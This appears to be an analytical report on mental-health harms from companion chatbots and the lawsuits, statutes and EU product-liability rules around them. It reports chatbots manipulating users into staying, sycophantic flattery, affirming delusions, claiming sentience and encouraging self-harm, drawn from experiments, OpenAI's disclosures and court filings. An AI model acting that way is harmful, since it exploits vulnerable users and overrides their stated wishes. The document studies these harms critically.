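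The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people in the conversation. In the experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a companion for 15 minutes, chose a farewell message and received a randomly assigned reply. When the companion replied with a polite goodbye, people stayed an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.2 more messages. When it replied "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6. Curiosity and irritation explained the extra messages, but enjoyment did not. In a sample of people who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

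The experiment found eighty extra seconds of use, which is not an injury, and it tested paid participants in a single session, so the result may not hold for lonely users after a year. It does show that a particular design overrides what people say they want, which is one way dependence could develop. The audit was simple enough that any of the companies could have run it on its own app.

### Answers to people in distress

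Researchers cannot ethically give suicidal people a chatbot that might encourage suicide, so they mostly test chatbots' replies. JCOTS describes a 2025 study that tested 25 popular chatbots with simulated teenagers in crisis, some of them suicidal. General assistants responded appropriately in more than 80% of cases, and companion apps in 22%. General assistants referred the user to a specific source of help in 73% of cases, and companion apps in 11%.

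These tests used plain statements of distress, but people often reveal distress in passing. The latest test, *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, examined how models respond when they do. Researchers at Oxford worked with three mental health support workers to write signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, such as poor sleep, lost appetite and withdrawal from friends. They put five signs into a 21-message conversation about everyday tasks, either all in the last message or spread across several messages, one at a time. They ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models in June and July 2026 and compared each final reply with the response the support workers expected.

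| Model | Met the standard when all signs came at once | Met the standard when signs came gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The standard was demanding, as GPT-5.5 suggested some kind of support in 71% of the gradual conversations, but the support workers usually wanted something firmer. The researchers tested the models without the safety filters and memory that companies add to their apps. A Claude model graded the replies, and a researcher who checked 80 of the grades largely agreed with them. Both limits could affect the absolute scores, but they are less likely to explain why every model did worse when the same signs came gradually.

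Research on suicidal thinking has had similar results. *Evaluating safeguarding* cites an experiment in which Liu and colleagues gave three assistants the same messages from a suicidal user, either as one prompt or as a five-turn conversation. The assistants intervened appropriately in 87.5% of cases with the single prompt and 50% with the conversation. In October 2025 OpenAI said that its latest models had stayed more than 95% reliable in a difficult set of long conversations about suicide and self-harm. That is a considerable achievement if it holds in ordinary use, but the company chose both the conversations and the standard.

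Tests with invented users cannot show what happens in real relationships that run to thousands of messages. A 2026 study that JCOTS describes examined more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had seriously harmed them. When these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in almost 10%. The study shows that chatbots gave these replies in real conversations, but the percentages do not apply to users in general because the researchers looked for people who had come to harm.

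In surveys, some chatbot users report benefits and others report harm. *Evaluating safeguarding* reports a late 2025 poll for the charity Mental Health UK, in which 37% of 2,000 adults said they had used a chatbot for their mental health. Of these users, 20% said it had helped them avoid a possible crisis, while 9% said it had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. Nobody checked these answers against medical records, and people are often poor judges of what would have happened without the chatbot.

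### Delusions

In 2025, two years after Østergaard's warning, psychiatrists began to describe patients whose delusions involved chatbots. That August, Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, said he had seen 12 people that year who needed hospital care after losing touch with reality while using chatbots. Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, later published a detailed account of a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot, which assured her she was not crazy. She had also gone without sleep and was taking prescribed stimulants, either of which can trigger psychosis.

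That case shows why clinical reports rarely establish the cause. People who are becoming psychotic often talk more, sleep less and look for confirmation, so intense chatbot use may be an early symptom. It may also make the illness worse, because a chatbot keeps agreeing late at night, when a tired friend would have acted as a check. The 19 users' chat logs contain pervasive flattery and claims by the chatbots to be sentient, which supports this second possibility. JCOTS also notes that *The New York Times* documented more than 50 psychological crises linked to chatbots within about a year. None of these sources has a comparison group, so they cannot show how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

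### What OpenAI measured

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it noticeably more eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. On 2 May, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company accepted that such behavior could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. It also said that some of its expert testers had felt something was slightly off before release, and that it had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage.

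According to The Decoder (2025), a technology news site, OpenAI blamed the problem partly on giving too much weight to users' immediate thumbs-up ratings. Later experiments support that explanation. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try agreeable, neutral and challenging chatbots, 55% chose to continue with the agreeable one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. OpenAI did not publish any measurement of the April update's effect on users' health, although it knew who had received the update and when.

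On 27 October 2025, OpenAI released its first estimates of how many users show signs of serious distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. The Australian Psychological Society calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, the suicide figure represents about 1.2 million people and the psychosis figure about 560,000.

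These shares depend on software that looks for rare events, so even a low rate of false alarms can inflate them. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million users are planning suicide, and that the software detects 900 of them but also wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else, or about 600 people. The company would then report 0.15%, although four in ten of the flagged users were not planning suicide. OpenAI acknowledged that it has to accept some false positives and that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. Its clinical experts agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable.

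Even a perfectly accurate count of distressed users would not show that ChatGPT caused their distress. Suicidal people make up a far higher share of callers to a crisis line, but that does not mean the line made them suicidal. OpenAI's figures are consistent with ChatGPT causing none of the distress, causing much of it, or talking many other users out of a crisis. To distinguish these possibilities, the company would have to follow similar people who used different versions of ChatGPT, or none, and compare their outcomes. It could do part of this whenever it gives an update to some users before others.

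The October figures are better evidence of what a company can find out. OpenAI could search a very large number of conversations for warning signs and compare its models on them. On its own set of difficult conversations about delusions and similar problems, the August version of GPT-5 replied acceptably 27% of the time and the October version 92%. On emotional reliance, the score rose from 50% to 97%. The scores measure replies, not users' health, but they show that the company could detect these weaknesses and largely correct them within about two months.

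### What Virginia's review concluded

The JCOTS report, written for Virginia's legislators in August 2026, is the most useful summary for companies of the gaps in the evidence. It finds little scientific evidence of "generalizable, population-level, causal connections" between chatbots' design features and emotional harm. According to the report, most studies are small, short or unrepresentative, and the products change so often that findings from different years may not be comparable. The report finds the same weaknesses in the evidence of benefit. In one study of chatbots trained to treat mental illness, symptoms improved after two months, but the benefit was negligible by the third.

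That judgment is sound for suicide, psychosis and disabling dependence. It needs a qualification for milder effects, because the trials by Kirk and colleagues and by Ibrahim and colleagues randomly varied a single design feature in samples that matched a national population. In these trials, warmth increased attachment and flattery slightly reduced satisfaction with other people. Evidence is still missing on whether these changes lead to illness, and how often. Knox and colleagues present the causal chains they propose, from the lack of a natural end to a relationship through to isolation or despair, as hypotheses for others to test.

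JCOTS nevertheless recommended legislation. It argued that some users had suffered extreme harm, that voluntary promises had failed with social media, and that companies hold the data outsiders would need to settle the question. These arguments support acting under uncertainty, but they do not strengthen the evidence of causation. The companies are also responsible for part of the uncertainty, since they could share records or run longer trials.

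The table below separates what the evidence establishes from what it only suggests. "First solid evidence" means the first study or documented case specific enough for a researcher to know what to look for, which is a lower standard than proof that chatbots cause the harm.

| Harm | Established | Suggested | Unknown | First solid evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worsened suicidal thinking | Some chatbots have encouraged self-harm, and many respond poorly to distress that emerges gradually | Such replies contributed to some deaths | How many people chatbots harm and how many they protect | March 2023, the Belgian case |
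| Reinforced delusions | Chatbots have affirmed delusions in real conversations | Long, flattering conversations make psychosis worse in vulnerable people | Whether a chatbot can cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well | October 2023, the messages in the Windsor Castle case; clinical reports from 2025 |
| Emotional dependence | Warmer models increase attachment in adults within four weeks | Replies that discourage leaving, and heavy use, deepen dependence | How often attachment becomes disabling, and what happens to teenagers or over several years | December 2022, the study of Replika posts; large randomized trials from March 2025 |
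| Grief over a changed or withdrawn companion | Some users feel intense distress when a company changes the product | Attachment and the urge to say goodbye grow with repeated use | How often the distress amounts to a recognized illness | December 2022, the same study, using posts about changes in 2020 |
| Loneliness and weaker ties with other people | Heavier daily use goes with more loneliness and less contact | Flattery makes human company less satisfying, and long-term use displaces it | Whether chatbots cause the loneliness or lonely people use them more | March 2025, the OpenAI and MIT trial; randomized evidence on flattery in May 2026 |

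## Lawsuits and statutes on companion chatbots, 2024 to 2026

Experiments can show that warmer chatbots make people more attached to them, but a court has to decide whether a particular product injured a particular person. American families began suing over companion apps in October 2024. By June 2026, more than 20 lawsuits were pending against OpenAI alone, and several states had passed laws on companion chatbots. No chatbot case is known to have reached a verdict by early December 2026, so most accounts of what a chatbot did to someone are still allegations.

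### Garcia's complaint

On 22 October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. According to the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), she alleges that the founders worked on a conversational model called LaMDA at Google and wanted to release it to the public in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. She also alleges that Google employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into text produced by such models, and that the founders left in November 2021 and launched Character.AI about a year later.

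Sewell downloaded the app on 14 April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mainly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and his mother alleged that he became addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone in his room, left the basketball team and did worse at school. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and suspected social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few last messages with a character that asked him to come home to her, and died by suicide.

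If Garcia was right about the warnings at Google, by 2021 people there had recognized a danger much like the one Weizenbaum described in 1976. The study of Replika posts and the press report of the Belgian death were also public by the time Sewell signed up.

### What the court decided in May 2025

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before trial. When considering such a request, an American judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. In an order filed on 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let almost all of Garcia's claims continue.

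The companies argued that Character.AI was a service and therefore outside product liability. Florida follows section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which gives tangible examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. American courts had disagreed about software. Verfassungsblog's *Chatbots, Teens, and the Lure of AI Sirens* (2025) describes a 2019 case in which a federal court in New Jersey decided that a program was not a product because it supplied information and recommendations. The program estimated the risk of releasing defendants before trial. In 2022, a Florida court applied product liability to Lyft's ride-hailing app, which had allegedly distracted a driver.

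Conway took the same approach as the Florida court. She held that Character.AI is a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims about defects in the app, but not her claims about ideas or expressions within it. On design, Garcia complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent content and gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering. She also complained about content, including sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide.

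This distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot than to Lyft, because a chatbot's stutter is a design choice that reaches the user as words. The European directive's exclusion of information raises a similar difficulty. Conway answered that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. On that reasoning, a claimant could use a conversation as evidence of a defective design without asking the court to treat the words themselves as the defective product.

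The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, barred every claim. In a motion quoted by AEI, a Washington think tank, Character Technologies said courts had consistently dismissed claims against media companies over speech, even when the speech had allegedly led a minor to suicide. The company also argued that its users had a right to receive what the characters wrote. Conway accepted that it could assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller assert the rights of young men barred from buying beer. But she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. The defendants had compared the characters with those in video games without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything. She cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company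 that leaves decisions to an AI tool is making an expressive choice.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the American free speech group FIRE, calls this analysis "cursory". *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on the blog of Eric Goldman, a law professor who often writes about internet cases, points to the qualifier "at this stage", which left the question open. The critics have a point, since an interactive story is not obviously less expressive than a video game, and denying it any protection would make it easier for governments to censor chatbots. But a ruling that the output is speech would not necessarily have ended Garcia's case, because an app's lack of an age check is a flaw whatever its characters write.

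Conway's ruling on negligence comes closest to the question of unknowable risk. The defendants said they had no duty to prevent a suicide because they had no special relationship with Sewell. Conway agreed that Garcia had cited no authority for such a relationship, since a software company does not have custody of a user the way a hospital has custody of a patient. Under Florida law, however, anyone who creates a foreseeable risk of harm and can control it must take precautions. Garcia had alleged at length that the defendants knew of the dangers, so her claim could proceed. Conway did not decide whether they actually knew. Garcia would have had to prove that at trial, where the companies could have presented evidence that they did not.

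Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app and was only an investor and a supplier of services. Conway let Garcia pursue two theories against it. The first was that Google had supplied a component, because it had allegedly contributed technology and helped integrate its models into the app. The second was that Google had knowingly assisted Character Technologies. To show the actual knowledge this theory requires, Garcia relied on Google's internal research into the dangers of its own models. This gives suppliers an awkward incentive not to do such research, because Garcia would have found it harder to accuse a supplier that had never studied the danger.

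Conway rejected only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact for such a claim, and the alleged conduct was directed at Sewell while his mother was absent. Someone who suffers distress but no recognized illness would face similar obstacles in Florida.

### Settlement and bankruptcy

Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle with Garcia on 7 January 2026, before any appeal court had reviewed these rulings. The judge dismissed the lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies settled other families' cases at the same time, including one over a second teenager's suicide. Law360's timeline, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, shows the Florida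 settlement still pending in late February, while lawyers argued over their fees. Other judges may find Conway's order persuasive, but they do not have to follow it, and no jury decided whether the app contributed to Sewell's death.

On 12 October 2026 Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision and halts most lawsuits against it. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would close the platform if it found no suitable buyer. Lawsuits were only one of the causes it gave, so the filing does not show how much liability alone contributed.

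*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports two winning bids from an auction in early December. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid more than $32 million in cash and other consideration for Character.ai's app, brand and AI models. Disney bid $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of Character.ai's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. As of 5 December, both sales still needed court approval, and a hearing was scheduled for 7 and 8 December. Character.ai expected to complete the sales around the end of the month.

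According to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character Technologies wants to sell its assets free and clear of existing claims, so that a buyer would not inherit lawsuits over what the app did under its previous owner. Bankruptcy courts often allow this, but the protection can depend on what the seller knew. In 2016 a federal appeals court in New York let people sue the reorganized General Motors over faulty ignition switches despite such a sale, because the old company had known or should have known of the defect and had not notified them of the sale. That decision would not bind the Delaware court, but a user who fell ill before the sale and heard nothing about it could make the same argument.

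The company's chat records have caused a separate dispute. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general moved to block the sale to protect children's privacy. They said the data included chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. Character Technologies has since said no accounts or data of users under 18 will go to Smirks and Pangs. It did not say in that announcement whether it will keep those records. Deleting them would protect the children's privacy but might destroy evidence that some of the children would need in court.

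According to Garcia, Google agreed in August 2024 to a $2.7 billion deal to license Character Technologies' model. The two winning bids total just over $52 million, and Character Technologies' other creditors will also have claims on that money. If a court accepts the theory that Google supplied a component, an injured user whose case has not settled may get more from Google than from the app's maker.

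### The cases against OpenAI and Google

On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Adam had used ChatGPT from September 2024 until his death by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents allege that he first asked for help with homework and came to treat the chatbot as a confidant, and that it validated his suicidal thoughts and helped him hide the signs from his family. They say OpenAI's systems recorded 213 mentions of suicide but never stopped the conversations. They asked the court for damages and for an order requiring age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about self-harm. In October 2025 they also alleged that OpenAI had relaxed its instructions for such conversations before Adam died.

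OpenAI publicly admitted that its systems had not behaved as intended in sensitive situations. On the day of the lawsuit, it wrote that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. These statements make it difficult for OpenAI to deny that it knew of the weakness from that date on, though they do not establish that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, demanded information from several companies on how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on minors.

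Lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI on 6 November 2025. One concerns Zane Shamblin, 23. The law firm McGuireWoods says in its briefing *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) that his family alleges ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after OpenAI upgraded it to GPT-4o. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, the chatbot praised him and wrote what amounts to a farewell when he indicated he was about to end his life.

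In February 2026 the San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and contributed to users' psychological decline. Coordination puts the preparation of the cases under one judge, so an early ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product could affect all of them.

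Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group that also represented Garcia, announced three more suits on 16 October and expects them to join the coordinated cases. In one, the family of 15-year-old Mathias Habib alleges that ChatGPT convinced him over three months of conversations that life was suffering. In the others, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that the chatbot caused their psychosis, from which they are recovering. Their cases may be an important test of whether a chatbot can cause psychosis, because the plaintiffs survived and can describe what happened.

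Some plaintiffs seek compensation for harm to people other than the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let the federal suit by Soelberg's estate continue even though the family had also sued in a California state court (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). The ruling concerned the overlap between the two suits, not whether OpenAI was liable.

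Google also faces a claim about its own chatbot. According to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*, a North Carolina couple allege that Google negligently put a dangerous version of Gemini on school laptops. They say it drew their previously healthy 13-year-old daughter into an obsession and coached her in planning suicide. If the allegations are true, they support the wide definition of an AI companion, because a school assistant is very different from Character.AI's romantic characters.

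On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint alleges that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that drove users to suicide and contributed to mass shootings (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). The attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Kentucky had sued Character Technologies in January, alleging that it failed to protect minors. A state that sues under consumer protection law can usually seek penalties for deceptive or unfair conduct without proving what made a particular person ill, which is the hardest part of the families' cases. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects other plaintiffs to use the Florida complaint as a guide, whether or not it succeeds.

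### How the companies defend themselves

OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint in November 2025. It denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. It also said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had evaded its safeguards and broken its terms of use. Those terms require parental consent for users under 18 and prohibit using the service for self-harm. OpenAI attributed any harm to Adam's misuse of ChatGPT, which it called unforeseeable.

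Arguing that a user misused a product in an unforeseeable way differs from arguing that nobody could have discovered how the product might harm the user. OpenAI's terms weaken the misuse argument, because a company that bans conversations for the purpose of self-harm must have expected some users to attempt them. The record of more than 100 referrals suggests that the safeguards worked many times, but if the figure is right, OpenAI's system also had more than 100 indications that this user was in danger.

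The argument about causation is stronger. Adam's parents must show that he would probably have lived if ChatGPT had been safer, and OpenAI can point to an illness that it says came first. Many suicides have several causes, and studies of averages cannot settle what caused a particular death. The Habib family anticipates this defense by alleging that Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that the police found no family or emotional cause. If this is correct, it rules out some alternative explanations, but not an illness that nobody had noticed. In *Garcia*, the defendants argued instead that the mother had not shown that she usually read warnings or monitored her son's use of technology. Conway replied that a plaintiff does not have to plead a history of heeding warnings.

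OpenAI also invoked Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for information that someone else provides. It protects a social network from many claims over its users' posts, but a chatbot's reply arguably does not count as someone else's information, because the company's own model produces it. A company can answer that the model builds its replies from other people's writing and from what the user types. Stan wrote in June 2026 that courts had already rejected Section 230 as a defense for chatbots. The order in *Garcia*, the best-known decision so far, contains no ruling on Section 230.

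The companies have relied surprisingly little on novelty as a defense. In *Garcia* they argued that chatbots resemble media courts already understand, such as video games and social media, so established protections for speech should apply. A company could consistently argue that its product is an old kind of expression with a new kind of danger, but the more closely it compares companions to earlier media, the less convincing its claim that nobody could have imagined the harm.

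No American court is known to have decided whether a chatbot maker can escape liability because the risk was unknowable. *Garcia* settled before anyone had to prove what the companies knew. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, the families do not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible at all. Under the rule in *Anderson*, OpenAI could offer evidence that nobody could have known of the danger when it supplied the product. But the Raines also argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and on Justice Broussard's view such evidence may be irrelevant to that claim.

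### State laws on companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that they define companions differently. California's law covers systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, but exempts uses such as customer service. It may cover a general assistant, or a video game character that can chat about matters unrelated to the game. New York's law covers systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. Washington's law, passed in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

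| State | In force from | Protocol for users in crisis | Disclosures and reminders | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 5 November 2025 | Detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services | Tell users at the start, and at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a human | Attorney general |
| California | 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm | Say that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled; remind minors to take breaks | People injured by a violation |
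| Washington | 1 January 2027 | Adopt and publish a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm | Say at the start and at regular intervals that the chatbot is not human, more often for minors | Attorney general and injured people, under consumer protection law |

A Californian who suffers an injury because an operator broke the law can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The fixed sum makes small claims more practical, but a family whose child has died would normally rely on actual damages and ordinary product liability. Breaking a safety law can also help prove negligence, because California courts presume a defendant was negligent if it violated a law meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred and the injured person was among those the law protects.

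The disclosure rules address the false belief that a chatbot is a person, which Garcia alleged her son held. They probably do less about attachment, since people grew attached to ELIZA and Replika even though they knew these were programs. The crisis protocols address a more serious danger, but they help only if the system recognizes the danger, and many models still miss distress that emerges gradually.

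These laws also require every operator to prepare for users with suicidal thoughts, so an operator cannot plausibly claim that nobody could have foreseen such users. A company that has written the required protocol has itself described the risk. New York's legislature passed its law in May 2025, and California's governor signed that state's law in October, so plaintiffs can make this argument about injuries after those dates even where the laws do not apply. A European court would not enforce either law, but it could treat them and the evidence lawmakers considered as signs that the danger was widely known by then.

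A law is weaker evidence of what companies could have known in earlier years or about other harms. Legislators sometimes act as a precaution before a danger is established, and a rule passed in 2025 cannot prove what a company could have discovered in 2022. The crisis protocols in New York and California concern suicide and self-harm, and do not require operators to look for delusions or prepare users for the loss of a companion. A company could therefore comply with both laws and still argue that it had no warning of those harms. Compliance would be some evidence of reasonable care, but it would not prove that a danger was undiscoverable.

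Another California law, also in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability. A companion maker could argue, for example, that nobody could have foreseen a particular kind of reply, but not that it escapes liability because nobody told the chatbot to write it. From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to a crisis service. These reports will give outsiders regular figures on a danger so far documented mainly in the companies' own records, though they will not cover how many users the chatbots harmed or helped.

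## Would the defense protect a companion maker today?

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers only products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, so no court has yet applied it to a companion app. To see how the defense might work, suppose a company launches a companion app in Germany, where the defense is available for apps, and a user named Jana falls ill.

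| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | The company launches the app |
| February 2027 | Jana, 26, who had mild depression as a student, signs up and starts talking to her companion most nights |
| June 2027 | The company installs a new model that remembers earlier conversations |
| November 2027 | An analyst at the company reports something odd in the new model's records |
| January 2028 | Jana loses her job |
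| April 2028 | She starts sleeping badly and avoiding her friends |
| May 2028 | University researchers publish the first account of the fault that the analyst noticed |
| September 2028 | A psychiatrist diagnoses severe depression |

Jana alleges three defects. When she wrote that she wanted to die, the companion comforted her but never suggested a crisis line or a doctor. It begged her to stay whenever she said goodnight, and it told her it had been lonely without her, which she says made her dependent on it.

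The last defect, which is hypothetical, arrived with the June update. The new model keeps notes on each user and rewrites them after every conversation. Each rewrite loses slightly more of the good news than the bad, so after several hundred conversations the notes describe a life of failure, and the companion talks to Jana as if they were accurate. The company has a better chance of using the defense for this defect than for the two well-documented dangers.

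### What Jana must prove first

The company might first argue that it provides a service, since the directive does not cover services as such. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) proposes a test based on who is using the software. Someone who buys a car is using a product, while a taxi passenger receives a service from a company that uses one. The institute, an independent body that drafts proposals for law reform, considers who chooses the software, decides when to run it, enters the instructions and checks the result. Jana does all of these things, so under this test the app is a product. One of the institute's examples is a companion chatbot that suggests suicide to a lonely user. The test is tentative until the European Court of Justice rules.

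The company's next argument is that the replies are only information. The institute would exclude information that a system displays, but not information that it generates. If a platform shows someone else's post with the wrong time for a horseradish treatment, the error is information, but if the platform's AI writes the recipe and gets the time wrong, the product has failed. On this view, even one harmful sentence from a companion could support a claim. A company could object that the recipe does the same damage whoever wrote it. Jana does not need to win this argument, because her complaint is about how the app behaved over many months.

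Jana's depression counts as damage because a psychiatrist diagnosed it and it requires treatment. The guilt and loneliness she felt in 2027 would not have been enough. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of users' complaints about Replika, suggests that its maker could be liable under the revised directive for any emotional or psychological harm. That is too broad, and the argument also relies on the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission has since withdrawn. If Jana learned of her illness, the defect and the company's responsibility in September 2028, she has three years from then to sue.

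Proving the defects will be harder. CEPA, a think tank that works on European policy, points out that people have had decades to settle what an aircraft should do, but not what a chatbot should do. A court would probably expect a companion to direct a suicidal user to help, since many chatbots already do. Whether dependence is a defect is more contentious, because the company can say that people pay for warmth. Jana can answer that the wellness app Flourish never used manipulative farewells when researchers tested it in 2025. According to the European Law Institute, it is unsettled whether European courts may weigh a product's benefits against its risks when deciding if it is defective.

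The memory fault is easier to classify as a defect once Jana can show it exists. The court can look beyond the app's condition in January 2027. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, explains that the directive relaxes the focus on the time of sale because makers now keep control of their products. Jana can ask the court to order disclosure of her notes, and if the company withholds them, the court must presume a defect. She probably couldn't use the separate presumption for obvious malfunctions, because no single reply from her companion looks wrong. The example in recital 46 is a glass bottle that explodes.

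The company's best chance of winning is to dispute causation. It will point to Jana's earlier depression and the loss of her job. The directive presumes a causal link when the damage is typical of the defect, but under recital 47 courts should judge this mainly from similar cases, and there may be few by 2028. Her better option is the presumption for claimants who face excessive difficulty proving causation and can show that a link is likely. European law already allowed some flexibility, since the European Court of Justice held in a 2017 case against Sanofi Pasteur that national courts could infer from strong circumstantial evidence that a vaccine had caused multiple sclerosis, even though medical research had neither established nor ruled out the link.

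The company can't deduct a share for the employer's part in Jana's illness, because the directive does not reduce liability when a third party's act contributed to the harm. A court may reduce the award if Jana's own fault contributed. National law also decides how to treat harm that involves the user's own decisions, such as a suicide attempt. Jana will also have to link each defect to a particular harm. A missing referral in April 2028 cannot have caused an illness that had already begun, but it may have delayed her treatment.

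### The missing crisis response

If Jana gets this far, the company has to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect. This argument fails for the missing crisis response. Researchers reported in 2016 that phone assistants answered statements about suicide inconsistently, and the Belgian case showed in March 2023 that a companion could encourage suicide. The danger was therefore discoverable by then at the latest, almost four years before the launch.

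The company might describe the defect more narrowly, for example as a filter that caught plain statements such as "I want to kill myself" but missed the hints Jana dropped over several weeks. That weakness was also discoverable before the launch. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and researchers measured the problem with gradual hints in the summer of 2026.

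The company could add that no filter catches every hint. If this is true, the app may not be defective, because people may not be entitled to expect a perfect filter. But the development risk defense should still fail, because courts in England and Germany have refused to apply it to known dangers that are hard to detect in a particular case.

### Design that fosters dependence

Dependence was discoverable by December 2022, when Laestadius and colleagues published their study of Replika users. The company's best reply is that nobody had shown dependence makes people ill. By January 2027, randomized trials had found that warmer chatbots increase attachment, but none had found that they cause depression. In August 2026, Virginia's reviewers had reported little evidence of a general causal link. The defense depends on whether anyone could discover the "defectiveness", and an app that people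 miss when they log off is not necessarily unsafe. On this view, the defect is discoverable only once someone can show that the app damages health.

This argument confuses discovering a danger with proving it. In the Mediator case, the French courts rejected the defense even though Servier could argue that no single warning proved its drug damaged heart valves. If the defense lasted until the danger was proven, it would protect companies for as long as nobody ran the necessary trials, which those companies are usually best placed to run.

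The lack of causal evidence helps the company more before the court reaches the defense, because Jana loses if the evidence is too thin to link dependence to her depression. If the court finds a link likely on the evidence available in 2027, the company will struggle to explain why it had no reason to investigate. The company has a better argument if the court relies on a large study from 2029. But the posts published in 2022 described distress, guilt and thoughts of self-harm among dependent users in enough detail for a researcher to know what to study.

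If the company argues that its app is not defective because everyone knows companions can be habit-forming and users accept the risk, as drinkers do with alcohol, it cannot also argue that the risk was undiscoverable. The defense should fail here as well.

### The memory fault

The memory fault is a harder case because nobody had described it when the company released the new model. Jana first argues that people already knew about this type of harm. In March 2025 Krook warned that a chatbot that keeps echoing a user's low mood could gradually deepen it. German courts have rejected the defense when people knew the general risk but not the specific flaw, as in the exploding bottle and airbag cases.

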